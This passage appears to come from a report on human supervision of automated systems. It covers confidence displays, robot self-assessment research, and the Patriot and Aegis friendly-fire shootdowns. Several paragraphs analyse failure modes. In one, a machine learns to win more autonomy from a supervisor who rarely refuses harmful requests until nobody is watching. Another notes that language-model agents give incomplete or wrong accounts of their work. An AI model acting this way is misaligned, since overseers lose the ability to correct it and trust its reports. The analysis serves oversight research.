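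The zones did help people understand events. When asked why one of the robot's resources had dropped, the second and third groups scored 86% and 79%, while the first group, whose display did not contain the answer, scored 31%. But participants could not reroute the robot or take control of it, so they could not respond to a prediction that the battery would run out by choosing a shorter route. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how such predictions would affect supervision. The researchers also did not compare trust with how well the robot performed, so the results cannot show whether the second group's extra trust was deserved.

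### Confidence in each case

The most specific information is a confidence level for each piece of advice, which some machines can calculate. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a flight simulator with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its confidence level, updated as they flew, and had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice.

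Tatasciore and colleagues report that this aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots did the opposite of any low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy on average but failed whenever that advice was right.

In their own experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found no such benefit. For 67 of the 131 students, the program labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told them that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The other 64 students saw no labels. Students with labels accepted 89% of the correct advice and rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for those without. The two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly.

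A comparison within the first group shows that the students had not ignored the labels. The last row combines the acceptance and rejection rates into a total.

| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 90% | 60% |
| Correct advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| Time per correct decision | 10.3 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
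| All decisions that were right | 88% | 82% |

Students were more sceptical of advice with the lower reliability label, took longer over it and found it harder work. They were less careful with advice that had the higher label. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The students' results differed from the pilots' largely because low confidence meant something different for each group. When there are only two options, someone whose advice is right 25% of the time can do the opposite and be right 75% of the time. Doing the opposite of advice that is right 60% of the time is right only 40% of the time, so the students never had a reason to reject advice outright and could use the labels only to decide how closely to look.

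On the "highly confident" missions, which were half of the total, students spent about 10 seconds on each decision and were right 88% of the time. If they had accepted all of this advice without checking it, they would have saved that time and been right 90% of the time. But they had nothing else to do with the time, and they would have let through the few confident errors, about two-thirds of which they caught. If one of those errors could kill someone, checking would be the right choice.

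Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that busy people depend more on a machine's confidence signals because they have less time to check for themselves. Other experiments fit this explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues cite work by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an aid to judge whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange. Showing the aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage did not improve how people used it. Wiczorek and Manzey found that people did better with an alarm that had a middle level, such as "potentially too high", than with one that was simply on or off. People in the alarm experiments also had a second task. Nobody has yet shown that workload explains the difference by giving the same confidence labels to busy and idle operators.

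### Letting the operator decide when to hand over

Operators may also supervise differently if they choose when a machine takes over. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 24 Army aviators. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, tuning a radio, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. Automation could take over any task and performed at a fixed level of about 80%, or 85% for the moving circle.

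A program estimated each aviator's workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate went too high, the program either suggested handing over a task, which the aviator could refuse, or took the task over without the aviator's approval. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the levels that triggered a handoff. The panel showed why the automation intervened but not how well it would do the task.

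Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs led aviators to rely on the automation more appropriately, while the extra panel did not raise trust. The evidence for the first conclusion is narrow, because only one of the separate trust measures differed after correction for multiple comparisons: aviators spent about 13% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated if they had agreed to the handoff, and 26% if the program had imposed it. Their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

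Looking less at an automated task may not mean that an aviator's trust is well calibrated. The automation's reliability never changed, so the experiment could not test whether aviators' trust would rise or fall with it. Aviators with a choice may also have handed over tasks when they felt able to leave them alone. They did understand the situation better, scoring 84% on questions about it against 64% after forced handoffs. But one of these questions was which tasks had been automated, which is easier to remember for someone who pressed the switch. More convincingly, their scores on the radio task averaged 69 with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones.

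Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel increased workload and advise leaving it off during demanding flights, but their own figures do not support this. The aviators' workload ratings were almost the same with the panel (61.0 out of 100) as without it (61.4). The conclusion rests on a combined measure in which multitasking efficiency had the most weight. But once the reversed scoring is undone, the printed averages show better efficiency with the panel, at about 0.80 against 0.63. Aviators with the panel also scored higher on questions about what would happen next. Either the printed averages or the interpretation must be wrong, so the advice to hide the panel needs better evidence.

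### When the information is worth reading

The supply robot from the earlier example shows why accurate information can fail to help. The robot makes 5 errors in 100 decisions, and each missed error loses 30 minutes, so a one-minute check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 3.3%. An operator who knows only the 5% average therefore checks every decision, which takes 100 minutes.

Suppose a machine makes five errors in 100 decisions, each check takes one minute, and each missed error loses 30 minutes. Checking then saves time only when the error rate is above about 3.3%, and checking every decision takes 100 minutes. Suppose a display also marks 20 decisions as risky. If these contain two of the errors, the other 80 still have an error rate of 3.75%, so the operator should go on checking them all, and the marks save no time even though they are informative. If the marked decisions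 contain three errors, the rate among the rest falls to 2.5%. The operator can then stop checking the rest, which reduces the total, including time lost to missed errors, to 80 minutes. With four errors in the marked group, the total is 50 minutes.

Reading the information also takes time. In the best of these cases, the marks save 50 minutes over 100 decisions, or 30 seconds each. A label that takes 5 seconds to read uses about 8 of those 50 minutes. An explanation that takes 40 seconds would use 67 minutes, so the operator would be better off without it. If a missed error wastes 100 minutes, even the easy decisions need checking, so any time spent reading the marks is lost.

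Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, found that information can require more effort than it saves. They built a fishing game that imitates the work of a mission commander on a US Navy patrol aircraft. Forty-five people directed drones by voice while other drones reported on the fish nearby. When a drone could not carry out an order, one group heard only "Error". A second group heard the kind of error, and a third also heard the cause, for example that the drone had run out of a certain bait.

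People with the fullest reports rated their workload significantly higher than those with the shortest, but they did not catch significantly more of the right fish or understand the situation better. Bond and colleagues think the steady stream of long messages forced people to keep listening and to wait for a gap before giving an order.

The fuller reports did help in some ways. People who heard only "Error" used more bait and other fishing supplies than the other two groups, and the group with the fullest reports never caught a wrong fish. Bond and colleagues recommend that the Navy keep such reports short or let users choose how much they hear. Showing the cause of an error on the screen might also work, since an operator can skip text but has to wait for a voice to finish.

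## Machines that assess and report their own competence

An operator can learn from a test record that mud stops the supply robot, but somebody still has to work out how muddy today's route is and whether the robot will arrive before dark. The robot has a map, a planned route and readings from its own sensors, so designers have tried to make it work this out and report its chance of failure on the trip. The operator can use that estimate to apply the checking rule, but will focus on the wrong trips if the estimate is wrong.

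### Five ways a plan can fall short

One method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, scores five parts of a machine's decision-making separately. Israelsen and colleagues, who developed it, use "self-confidence" to mean these scores, not a feeling.

| Factor | What it assesses | How the supply robot could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the machine has turned the instructions into the right task | It applies "stay off the bridge" only to the outward trip |
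| Model and data validity | Whether its model of the world matches what it observes | Its map shows a dry track where there is now mud |
| Solver quality | Whether it can find a good enough plan with the time and computing power it has | It stops searching before it finds the shorter route |
| Expected outcome | Whether the plan is likely to meet the required standard | Even the best route will probably take until after dark |
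| Historical performance | What past attempts at similar tasks suggest | Other robots have often got stuck on this track |

A person has to set the standard for each score. Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for the solver quality and expected outcome scores. The robot can test a plan against its own model of the task, but it has no simple way to test whether that model covers everything the operator cares about.

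### From simulated trips to a phrase

To assess the expected outcome, the robot simulates its plan many times, with chance events such as wheel slip varying from run to run. It then compares the runs that beat the standard with the runs that fall short. Let G be the average margin above the standard, counting every shortfall as zero, and S the average shortfall, counting every success as zero. The ratio G/S can be anything from zero to infinity, so Israelsen and colleagues convert it to a score between −1 and 1:

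score = (G/S − 1) ÷ (G/S + 1) = (G − S) ÷ (G + S)

Suppose the standard is to arrive by dark. In 100 simulated trips, the robot arrives 20 minutes before dark 60 times, 10 minutes after dark 30 times, and 30 minutes after dark 10 times. G is then 0.6 × 20 = 12 minutes, and S is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 6 minutes. The ratio is 2 and the score is 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) turned such scores into five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. A score between 0.25 and 0.75 counts as "good", so the robot would report "good confidence" in a trip with a 40% chance of ending after dark.

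On a second route, the robot arrives 2 minutes before dark in 95 simulated trips and an hour after dark in the other 5. G is 1.9 minutes and S is 3 minutes, so the score is −0.22, which counts as only "fair", although this route meets the standard far more often than the first. Ranking the first route higher makes sense if every minute matters equally, because the robot arrives 6 minutes early on average by the first route and about a minute late by the second. But if the mission fails as soon as night falls, the second route is better. Israelsen and colleagues say a simple ratio of successes to failures suits such yes-or-no tasks. With that ratio, the first route scores 0.2 ("fair") and the second 0.9 ("very good").

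An operator who hears only "good confidence" can't tell which calculation produced the phrase, and can't convert it into a chance of failure without knowing how the simulated trips turned out.

An outcome score can also be low either because the task is difficult or because the machine has planned poorly. In Israelsen and colleagues' test case, a truck delivers doughnuts through a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. In one simulation on an easy map, the truck's planning software stopped before it had found a good plan, and the outcome score was −1. An operator might have cancelled the delivery because the roads seemed too dangerous, when the truck only needed more time to plan.

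The solver-quality score helps separate these causes by comparing the truck's planner with a slower, more thorough one. The truck can't run the thorough planner on every trip, so Israelsen and colleagues trained a model on 341 randomly generated road networks to predict that planner's results. They also compared planners directly. On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about equally well, but on one with 45 junctions, planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. An operator who had seen the truck plan well on the smaller network would have had no warning that it would plan badly on the larger one.

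Israelsen and colleagues also describe an online experiment in which 255 people approved or cancelled the truck's deliveries. People who saw both scores, translated into words, completed more deliveries on average than people in the other groups. Participants could not intervene once the truck had set off, so the experiment tested how well they chose tasks for the truck, not how closely they needed to watch it.

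### What people do with a robot's report

Conlon and colleagues tested the reports with operators who could take over. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a mostly dark grid to a goal. When the robot drove itself, debris knocked it off course, and falling into a crater ended the mission. Participants could switch between automatic and manual driving at any time, or abort the mission.

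Operators started each mission with 5 bonus points and lost 5 points for a failure, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for each manual move. An operator choosing between aborting and letting the robot drive all the way should therefore have aborted only if the chance of failure was above 60%.

Before a mission, the software simulated the robot's plan 100 times on that layout and reported a phrase. Some participants saw these computed reports, while others saw phrases picked at random. Everyone also did some missions with no report.

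People failed significantly less often with computed reports than with none. They also aborted more often when they had a report. An aborted mission scores 2 points more than a failed one, but the robot still doesn't reach its goal, so fewer failures need not mean more successful missions. The effect seems smaller than the 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1) given in the paper, because the paper's test statistic and number of missions imply about 0.15. The test also treats every mission as independent, although each person did about eight, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

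Trust ratings rose slightly with computed reports, but not significantly. This is consistent with the reports working as intended, because an accurate report should raise trust before an easy mission and lower it before a hard one. Participants rated their trust only after a group of missions, when these changes would have largely cancelled out.

Operators did more of the driving themselves on missions where the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and left more to the robot when it reported "good" or "very good" confidence. In Lee and See's terms, their reliance had become more specific. The published results do not establish whether the operators' total effort fell.

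People tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. After a random "very bad" on an easy grid, they lost points by making needless manual moves. After a random "very good" on a hard grid, they let the robot move on its own, and it ran into craters. Each person had only a few missions, so they had little chance to discover that these reports were random.

Even the computed reports may have misled some operators. Some of the robots followed their plan only half the time and otherwise moved at random. The paper describes the simulations used for the reports as following the plan. If so, the reports would have overrated these robots.

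### Reassessing during the trip

A robot's report on its own competence can become wrong if, for example, a tree falls across the track. The robot could keep rerunning the simulations the report is based on, but this takes a lot of computing. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, found that one reassessment took about 46 seconds on average, even with only ten simulated runs. Every second, their robot instead makes a check that takes 0.003 seconds. It compares its actual position with the positions that the last simulations predicted, and runs new simulations only if the difference is surprising enough.

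The robot measures surprise as the chance, according to its own predictions, of an observation less likely than the actual one. Suppose the simulations predict that the supply robot will be 60 metres along the track after a minute, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. If it is at 58 metres, a larger deviation had a 62% chance, so nothing seems wrong. If it is at 50 metres, that chance was only about 1%. With a threshold of 5%, this would trigger new simulations and a new report to the operator.

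Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir tried seven thresholds in a simulated space with rough ground and an unexpected wall. With higher thresholds, the robot reassessed itself more often. Its reports became more accurate, but it spent a larger share of the mission computing. At a threshold of zero, it never updated its first report. The researchers suggest a high threshold for a Mars rover, where caution matters most, and a low one for a food-delivery robot, which shouldn't stop often to reassess itself.

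The researchers judged each report's accuracy by comparing it with the one the robot would have produced by rerunning its simulations at every step, not with whether the robot reached its goal. If the simulator modeled the ground incorrectly, both reports would be wrong, but the original would still count as accurate if the two matched.

In ten demonstrations with a real robot, somebody put a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, reran its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". After the supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so these trials do not show whether the reports would reduce an ordinary supervisor's workload. An operator watching the video would have seen the box long before the simulations finished. Such alerts should be more useful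 to an operator who has several robots and cannot watch them all, since failure to notice trouble caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

### Checking the designers' assumptions

A robot can also estimate its chances from past trips. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, begin with the assumptions that designers make when they write a robot's decision-making software, for example that the wheels grip or that the camera works. The designers add a small program to check each assumption during the task. The robot then finds past cases in which these checks gave similar results and uses them to correct its plan:

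predicted total time = time so far + planned remaining time × correction

Suppose the supply robot has driven for 10 minutes and its plan allows 20 more when it detects that its wheels are slipping. In the five most similar past cases, the rest of the trip took 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4 times as long as planned, so the predicted totals for this trip are 32, 36, 40, 46 and 58 minutes. If the operator needs the supplies within 45 minutes, three of the five predictions are fast enough, and the robot reports a 60% chance of success. The operator can use this figure directly in the checking rule, unlike a report of "good confidence".

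Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a real robot arm that arranged coloured blocks. They report that its predictions were accurate, including when conditions changed partway through a task. They acknowledge that writing the checks takes effort that designers could have put into improving the robot's performance.

Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated machine depends on a huge number of assumptions, and that nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. A broken assumption may also do no harm. Using past cases partly addresses this last point. If slipping wheels never delayed earlier trips, the correction stays close to 1 and the robot does not raise a false alarm. But the method can't correct for an assumption that no designer thought to check. Cao and colleagues criticize Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for lacking a systematic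 way to identify all the factors and combine them.

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second model that estimates whether the first prediction is right. It uses four facts:

- how closely the current situation resembles the past cases;
- how sure the first prediction was;
- how much of its predicted total time or other cost the robot has already used;
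- how much of the task it has finished.

If the five past cases in the example came from gravel and the robot is now in deep sand, the second model can lower the 60% figure because those cases are little like the current one. The operator can easily combine the two models' results. If the first model predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 30% chance of being right, the chance of success is 30%.

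Cao, Crandall and Goodrich judged the models on calibration and discrimination. A calibrated robot succeeds on 80% of the trips it gives an 80% chance of success. A robot with good discrimination gives higher chances to the trips that succeed than to those that fail. A robot that reports "90%" before every trip is well calibrated if 90% of the trips succeed, but its reports don't help the operator choose which trips to watch. Good discrimination without calibration is also risky, because the operator can rank the trips but doesn't know how far down the ranking to check.

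The second model calibrated the predictions as well as two standard statistical corrections. It also distinguished right predictions from wrong ones very well, even where the first model was much worse at telling success from failure. The researchers chose the faults in these tests, such as a noisy camera or a change in the robot's speed, so the results are weaker evidence about faults that nobody expected.

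### Earning autonomy from approvals

A machine can use its self-assessment to decide how much supervision to request, instead of giving the operator a score. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine with four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person performs the action. At the second, the machine asks for approval before acting. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it. At the highest, it acts unsupervised. The machine learns from approvals, refusals and overrides how people are likely to respond in each situation. It then chooses the level with the lowest expected penalty, which includes a penalty for using the person's help. It must ask permission before trying a level it has not yet been allowed to use.

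In one simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. In its first run, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions and did 42% unsupervised. By run 150, it did 87.5% unsupervised, left the rest to a person and no longer asked for approval. It needed about 275 human responses to learn this for a single route, and about 375 when the routes varied. The robot got these responses from supervision it would have needed anyway, so the learning added no work.

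This large drop in supervisory load depends on the supervisor being right about the machine. Basich and colleagues define the machine's competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the human responds. By their own account, the system is only as competent as the human believes it to be. They assume that the human responds consistently and, at least initially, knows the system well. The method therefore needs an operator who already has the knowledge that a self-assessing machine should supply.

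The coding-agent approvals in the previous sections suggest what can go wrong. Suppose 5% of a machine's requests are harmful and its supervisor refuses only 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did. The machine then has about 0.7% of its requests refused and learns to predict approval nearly every time. It will request more autonomy, which the same supervisor will probably grant. After that, nobody is watching, so the machine gets no more responses that could correct the mistake.

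Basich and colleagues reply that supervisors will learn from watching the machine and that their responses will eventually stabilize. They suggest a training period and shared criteria for approval. Both should help with frequent, visible errors, but less with a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, since most supervisors would grant full autonomy before seeing it.

A careful supervisor may also be unable to teach a machine the limits of its competence. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can push doors open but can't pull them, and has no way to distinguish the two kinds. Its supervisor correctly approves every push door and refuses every pull door, but these responses look random to the robot. It would settle on a low level of autonomy for all doors, which is safe but leaves the supervisor with unnecessary work. To learn which doors it can open, the robot would need a sensor or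 a label that distinguishes them.

### Deciding when to ask for help

A request for help is the simplest report a machine can make about its competence, but a machine may also request help for other reasons. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot arm that collected objects from shelves. Working alone, the robot succeeded 97% of the time on clear shelves and 75% of the time on cluttered ones. It could ask a human supervisor to use a joystick to collect an object, and the supervisor could also interrupt unprompted.

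The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 when it failed, earned 1 when it asked for help, and earned nothing when the supervisor interrupted. On a cluttered shelf, where the robot had a 75% chance of success, an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than asking for help. The risk of interruption lowered that average, and asking was better once the chance of an interruption exceeded 20%.

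Mangalindan and colleagues estimated from 33 people's behaviour that supervisors interrupted 6% of a robot's attempts on cluttered shelves when their trust was high and 57% when it was low. They then programmed the robot to estimate the supervisor's trust from past events and to ask for help on cluttered shelves when trust was probably low. Eighteen other people worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust. The median score was 84 with the robot that estimated trust and 69 with the other.

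The robot that ignored trust never asked for help. Its designers had calculated that attempting a cluttered shelf was worth 1.02 points on average, barely more than the 1 point for asking. The experiment therefore compared asking at certain moments with never asking, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from estimating trust. A robot that asked on every cluttered shelf would have been a useful third case.

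The researchers also suggest that asking for help with hard tasks can repair trust, perhaps because the robot seems careful. Their model gives a 13% chance that low trust becomes high after such a request, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The more serious difficulty for a supervisor is that this robot's silence does not indicate a lower risk of failure. Every cluttered shelf carried the same 25% risk, but the robot asked for help only when it predicted that the supervisor would interrupt. It went ahead without asking when the supervisor trusted it, and those supervisors were also the least likely to step in. Going ahead was reasonable when a success earned 3 points and a failure lost 4. If a failure lost 10, an attempt on a cluttered shelf would lose 0.25 points on average (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 10 = −0.25), and the robot should ask every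 time, however much the supervisor trusts it. An operator who takes silence as a sign of competence therefore needs to know what makes the machine ask for help.

### When the machine is wrong about itself

All these methods compare the present with something the machine already has, such as a simulator, a list of assumptions or a record of human responses. New conditions can make any of these misleading. If the supply robot's simulator treats wet clay as firm ground, all of its simulated trips will succeed. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind the scores come largely from the machine's own version of the task, and compare the danger to people being too unskilled to recognise their lack of skill. They write that a machine can, at best, detect only what its designers built it to look for.

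The surprise check helps once the robot slows down in the clay, but by then the robot may be stuck. The check also detects only problems that affect the quantities it monitors. If a robot drives smoothly to the wrong building, its position will match its simulations' predictions at every second, so the check will miss the error.

An operator who relies on a self-assessment can therefore end up worse off than one who has none. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, checking only the 20 risky ones, which contained 4 of the 5 errors, halved the total time lost to 50 minutes. Suppose the robot itself flags those 20, then moves to a new environment where it makes 15 errors per 100 decisions, with still only 4 among the 20 it flags. At one minute per check and 30 minutes per missed error, an operator who checks only the flagged decisions misses 11 errors and loses 350 minutes. An operator without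 flags, who knew only the old 5% average, would have checked everything and lost 100 minutes.

One way to catch this is to compare each recorded prediction with the result. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the supply robot predicts a 90% chance of success on each of ten trips and succeeds on nine, its score is 0.09. If it keeps predicting 90% in the rainy season but succeeds on only five of ten trips, its score rises to 0.41. A lower score means better predictions, but not necessarily a more capable robot, since a robot that always predicts failure and always fails gets a perfect score of zero.

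Operators need the same kind of record for agents built on language models, because these agents can describe their work fluently whether or not it succeeded. Sun and colleagues and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found incomplete or wrong accounts, but too few to give an error rate, and those accounts concern work already done. An operator could measure how well an agent predicts its own success by asking for its percentage chance of success before each task and scoring the answers against independent tests of the results. A good score on routine coding would still be weak evidence of how well the agent predicts its success on an unfamiliar kind of task.

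A Brier score also takes time to build up. An operator who needs an earlier warning in new conditions can check a few decisions that the robot did not flag. In the example above, checking ten of the 80 unflagged decisions at random takes 10 minutes. The chance of finding an error is 12.5% in familiar conditions and 79% on the new ground, so finding one is a good reason to stop relying on the flags and check every decision until someone has found out what changed.

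## Competence knowledge in military operations: air defence, armed robots and targeting

An air-defence crew's knowledge of their system's limits helps only if they have time to act on it. The operator of a supply robot who starts to doubt it can spend ten minutes checking a few of its decisions, but an air-defence crew may have one minute to decide whether a symbol on a radar screen is a missile aimed at them or a returning allied aircraft.

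### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them by flight path and other signs, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

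During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

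Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado had just begun to descend when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The classification criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) radio signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. It received no reply, and the Patriot crew fired.

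The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a figure of less than 10 seconds. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army, but he mentions the figure only in passing. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so its estimate is probably better.

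Even with a minute, the crew could do little to check the software's label. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

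The crew could still have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the track had been a missile, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failed IFF and found that the crew followed the rules and was not negligent. The British inquiry agreed that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the shot. It also listed the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the missing codes as contributing factors.

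After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further shot. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later in the invasion, radar interference created a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, but its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

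The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Knowing the software's error rate would not have let the officer predict what the order would do. Commanders had introduced standby to add a human decision, but it also created a new way to fire by accident. Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that the Army later replaced standby with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each shot.

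### What the Army knew and what crews knew

The Army had evidence of Patriot's main weaknesses before the war. The table combines findings from Hawley, the Defense Science Board and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Weakness | Evidence before the war | What crews had in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| The software can mistake aircraft for missiles | Operational tests, and reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War | Nothing about it in their training or procedures |
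| IFF often fails | Many training exercises | Software that counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile |
| Automatic mode copes badly with ambiguous situations | Studies done before Patriot entered service in 1984 | Guidance that made automatic mode the default |

Hawley gives several reasons why this evidence never reached crews. Developers treated misclassification as a technical fault and looked for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence. They assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether operators could. When tests showed that people were struggling, evaluators often called it a training problem to fix later, and it usually went unfixed.

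Patriot's apparent success in 1991 also made the warnings easy to ignore, even though shooting down missiles is little evidence of how often the software mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles.

Training taught crews to trust the system without showing them how it failed. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills", and units judged crews by how well they performed them. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on false alarms or the threats in Iraq. An operator who has never practised spotting the system's classification errors is unlikely to recognise one within a minute.

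Crews needed more than a general warning that the software sometimes misclassifies aircraft; they needed knowledge they could apply to the track in front of them. For example, trainers could have told them that a friendly jet descending towards its base can look like an anti-radiation missile, and that its label may change within seconds. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, follow Lee and See in recommending that training cover how reliable a system is, why it fails, and how the situation affects it.

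The error rate that matters to a crew can also be very different from the one a tester would report. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot shot down two of them, or one in 20,500. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The 18% is closer to what a crew about to fire needs to know, because it estimates the share of apparent targets that are really friendly. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 11 engagements and excludes any false targets on which crews held their fire.

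The Defense Science Board wrote that with about 60 Patriot units in the field, crews may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. It also wrote that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, which made an aircraft's failure to reply to an IFF query weaker evidence that it was an enemy.

This record suggests that the sky is not an easy place for autonomous weapons. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that they may work at high altitude or in structured airspace, where sensors can tell objects apart more easily than in a city street. But the Tornado was shot down while following the published speed and height procedures for its return. Hawley points out that Patriot works in the more crowded lower airspace, while its automatic mode came from Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear missiles at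 the edge of space.

### How far the comparison with Aegis holds

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job on cruisers and destroyers as Patriot does on land. According to CSET, both systems can leave identification and firing to people, automate only identification, or fire by themselves unless somebody stops them. Aegis crews can also automate several functions separately, such as sending IFF queries within one area or clearing false tracks from the screen, while making the other decisions themselves. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence it.

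The two services also staffed and trained their crews differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do the work by hand even in an automated mode. In a Patriot battery, two people in a van ran the engagement. CSET concludes that the Army favoured the machine's decisions and the Navy favoured people's.

The Navy told its crews about one of the weaknesses the Army left out. In a 1991 training manual quoted by CSET, it warned that IFF equipment might well be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply. But it also told crews to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. An Aegis crew with a minute to decide would therefore have reached the same conclusion as the Patriot crew, despite knowing that faulty equipment could explain the missing reply.

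Aegis crews can also rely too little on the system. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. By CSET's account, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. A crew that relied more on the software might have held fire.

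A shootdown in 2024 looks more like the Patriot cases. On 22 December, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. It shot down one, whose crew ejected and survived, and its second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the Navy's investigation that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly on that voyage. Several crew members knew about the faults, but the people on watch during the shootdown didn't know the IFF was not working.

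A data link that shares aircraft positions had also been unreliable for weeks, and the *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. Investigators still found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him. The Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships.

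U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion across the group. This public summary leaves out the IFF fault. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the crew needed more practice together, and would miss that they also needed to be told that their equipment was broken.

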